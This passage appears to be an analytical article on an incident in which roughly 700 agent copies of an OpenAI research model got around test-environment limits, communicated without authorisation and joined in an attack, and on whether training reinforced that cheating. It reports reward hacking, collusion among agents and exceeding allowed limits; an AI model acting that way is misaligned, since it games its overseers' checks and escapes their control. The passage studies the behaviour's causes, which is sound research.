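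The 700 agents were copies of a few models, mainly one internal research model, and they read the same messages, so their choices were not independent. The incident shows that this model could behave this way under these conditions and that the behaviour could spread quickly, but it isn't 700 separate demonstrations of the same learned goal.

There is some evidence that training contributed. OpenAI reviewed a training run that helped produce the main model and found that attempts to get around the test environment's limits became more common as training went on. Some of this cheating earned reward, so training reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during a training run, and OpenAI believes it began as an extension of what models had learned from tasks where they were allowed to work together.

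This history resembles two failures seen in simpler agents. In training, cheating raised the reward without serving the designers' purpose, as when the hiders in hide-and-seek left the arena. In the July test, similar behaviour continued where it brought no benefit, as when the CoinRun agent kept going to the end of the level after the coin had moved. But the CoinRun researchers controlled what the agent learned from and moved only the coin. The July test differed from training in many ways at once, including impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from hundreds of other agents. OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating may have contributed to the behaviour in July.

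The incident therefore supports the view that training can leave agents with a persistent tendency to cheat and to cooperate without permission. It doesn't show that they had learned a single stable objective, because a tendency to keep trying, a habit of reasoning about scorers and a readiness to accept requests from other agents could together have produced the same attack.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by running the same model on impossible tasks in a secure environment, telling some agents truthfully that the flag alone is enough, and giving others no messages from their peers. They could also train a comparison model without rewarding the cheating. METR's remit in August did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including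 whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. METR's team could not question the main model directly, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.
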